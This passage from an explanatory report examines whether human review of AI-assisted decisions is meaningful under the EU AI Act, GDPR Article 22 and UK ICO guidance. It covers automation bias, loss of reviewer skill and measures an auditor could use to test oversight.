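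Even a strict regulator would find a violation hard to prove. An official who signs one wrong draft may have relied on the AI too much, or may have read the draft carefully and made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect evidence to come from experts who examine many decisions and their time stamps. In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was, such as when reasonable people disagree about whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair.

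The duties may not apply to some systems at all. The Act exempts certain systems in the listed areas when they pose no significant risk, and the provider makes that assessment itself. A provider might argue that its software only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can still give such software a large influence over the result.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to follow that research. This would let the requirements change as the evidence improves, but the research is unsettled, and a company could cite whichever studies suit it. They also acknowledge that industry may have too much influence over standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*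 (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in how the standards are drawn up.

They also warn against overcorrecting. A provider worried about automation bias could design its system to make reviewers doubt everything, and people would then lose benefits or jobs because a reviewer overruled a correct output.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Data protection law already regulates some of these decisions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company generally can't rely on automation alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22. A company can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision, so regulators have had to work out when a signature counts as human involvement.

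Since the UK changed its version of the rule in 2025, the law has treated a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, an organisation that makes such a decision with a significant effect must tell people about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. An organisation that claims its reviewers are meaningfully involved avoids these duties, which is a reason to check the claim.

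The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A token check doesn't count. In 2019, the ICO summarised earlier guidance that reviewers shouldn't routinely apply the system's recommendation, and should weigh all the available data and other relevant factors.

The official who signs 80 drafts in four hours might pass the part of this test about authority, but would have trouble weighing all the evidence in the three minutes available for each. The word "routinely" is also hard to apply, because even a careful official will agree with almost everything if the system is accurate.

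The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score. If it did, producing the score could itself count as an automated decision, even though an employee at the lender could decide otherwise. A company could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still break the GDPR.

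Many organisations seem to lack effective human oversight of AI. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. These employers may not be typical, but they knew that the regulator was looking. The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was not yet final in mid-November 2026, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has also asked for evidence on AI agents, including how to log what they do and who is legally responsible for the data.

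### Whether oversight rules can do harm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green's first objection is that most people can't do what the policies expect. They don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes, and their reasons for overriding it are often bad.

Green therefore also objects that oversight that doesn't work, but that everyone believes does, makes systems governments shouldn't be using seem legitimate. An agency that would never let a flawed system decide benefits by itself may adopt it because an official will sign each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had no say in choosing the system and little chance of catching the error. Staff in the Robodebt scheme were in this position. A recommendation may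 have protected Kentucky's judges from blame, but a low-paid reviewer is more likely to be blamed.

Suppose the benefits system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and the agency tells the public that its officials will catch half of the errors. If they catch only 10%, 18 wrong decisions get through instead of 10. The agency has underestimated the harm, and might have rejected the system if it had known.

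Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and submit both to democratic review before it adopts the system. This moves the burden of proof from the official to the people who buy the system. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the reviewer. Without one, all 20 errors would remain, and even a weak reviewer stops two of them.

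There are good reasons to keep human review if it passes such a test. The court experiment described earlier suggests that people can catch serious errors when they have time and the evidence is easy to find. A person can also consider facts that aren't in the file, such as an applicant's explanation that a payslip belongs to a relative with the same name. But the test has to match real working conditions. An agency that tests officials on a quiet morning, with ten minutes per draft, learns little about how well they will review when they have only three minutes for each.

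Green's proposal would take time, and a strict version could delay systems that are better than the officials they assist. An agency could shorten the delay by starting with a small trial, if it is willing to stop when officials catch too few of the system's errors.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A test done before adoption may also go out of date, because reviewers can get worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Better automation gives operators less practice, yet they have to take over in the hardest cases.

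The evidence for the full argument is weaker than the slogan makes it sound. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of its sources are developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration, which don't measure a change in skill. Another source, Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers, shows how people oversee agents but not whether they got worse at it.

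The paper also cites *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. Brain recordings showed weaker connectivity in those who used the language model, but that could mean they were doing less of the writing at the time. A later session is more relevant, because people who had used the model then wrote without it and still showed weaker connectivity. However, only 18 participants returned for that session, and none of them had to find an AI's mistakes.

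More direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

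A loss of that size would lead reviewers to miss more of the AI's errors. In the earlier example, reviewers are right on 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong and keep 90% of those right answers, for a catch rate of 72%. If the 80% fell by the same proportion as in Poland, to 63%, the catch rate would drop to 57%.

Spatola describes research more directly about oversight. People relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers. When the AI later made mistakes, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting them, even obvious ones. This might reflect misplaced trust more than lost skill. The difference matters because warning people about errors can quickly correct misplaced trust but can't restore a skill.

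Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, rotate them between jobs and enforce breaks. They also recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. A programmer who uses a coding agent can't easily meet that last condition, because the programmer both approves each command and wants the work finished.

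These measures are sensible even if the loss of skill turns out to be small, but they cost money every week. An employer trying to save on wages is unlikely to adopt them without outside pressure.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can apply that pressure only by looking at what reviewers do. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often cite an organisational chart as proof that they meet the AI Act's duty to assign oversight. A chart shows who is responsible but not whether that person had time to review anything. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 suggest four better measures.

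| What the law requires | What an auditor could measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary support for reviewers | Time per case | Approvals faster than anyone could read the case |
| Ability to notice problems and interpret outputs | Catch rate and false rejections on test cases | Reviewers miss most planted errors, or catch them only by rejecting many correct outputs |
| Effective oversight while the system is in use | Share of outputs that take effect through a bypass | The share rises whenever the queue grows |
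| Authority to override and stop the system | What happens to people who do so | They miss targets, lose pay or lose their jobs |

Average time per case can hide rushed approvals. An official who signs 40 drafts in 10 seconds each and spends nearly six minutes on each of the other 40 averages three minutes, which looks fine. The auditor should instead count the drafts signed faster than a competent person could read them. Some fast approvals will be legitimate, such as when an official returns to sign a draft they have already read, so the auditor should also look at a sample of cases.

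Test cases are most informative when the auditor compares busy periods with quiet ones. Suppose the office plants 80 errors in each, and officials catch 60 in quiet periods but only 40 in busy ones. The catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, and this drop of 25 percentage points, give or take about 15, is unlikely to be due to chance. If the same officials worked on similar drafts with the same software, the most likely cause is the workload, which is the agency's responsibility.

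The auditor should record who made each bypass possible. If 1,000 drafts took effect unread in a month, 700 of them because the vendor's starting mode released them, the agency should change that mode or ask the vendor to, rather than retrain officials.

Officials rarely stop a whole system, so statistics won't show much about how employers treat those who do. The auditor can read every case and check how long the system stayed off, who turned it back on and whether the lost time counted against the official's target. If nobody has ever stopped the system, a drill can show whether officials know how to stop it and think they are allowed to.

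A deployer that keeps its logs for only the six months Article 26 requires will have no logs for half of the year an annual audit covers. The auditor also needs the logs to show when the reviewer opened and approved each case, which Article 26 doesn't specify.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several of the same measures but warn that they amount to surveillance at work, and that people will adapt to whatever an employer counts. Officials who know the auditor looks for fast approvals can leave drafts open while they do something else. Catch rates are harder to fake, so the auditor should give them more weight than time spent on each draft. The auditor can judge the agency from figures for each team and hour, without needing officials' names.

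An audit has little effect unless a bad result has consequences for the organisation. If officials catch 10% of planted errors, the agency shouldn't be able to cite their review as its main safeguard. It could give them more time and test them again, or seek approval for the system based on how many people it would harm if nobody checked its decisions.
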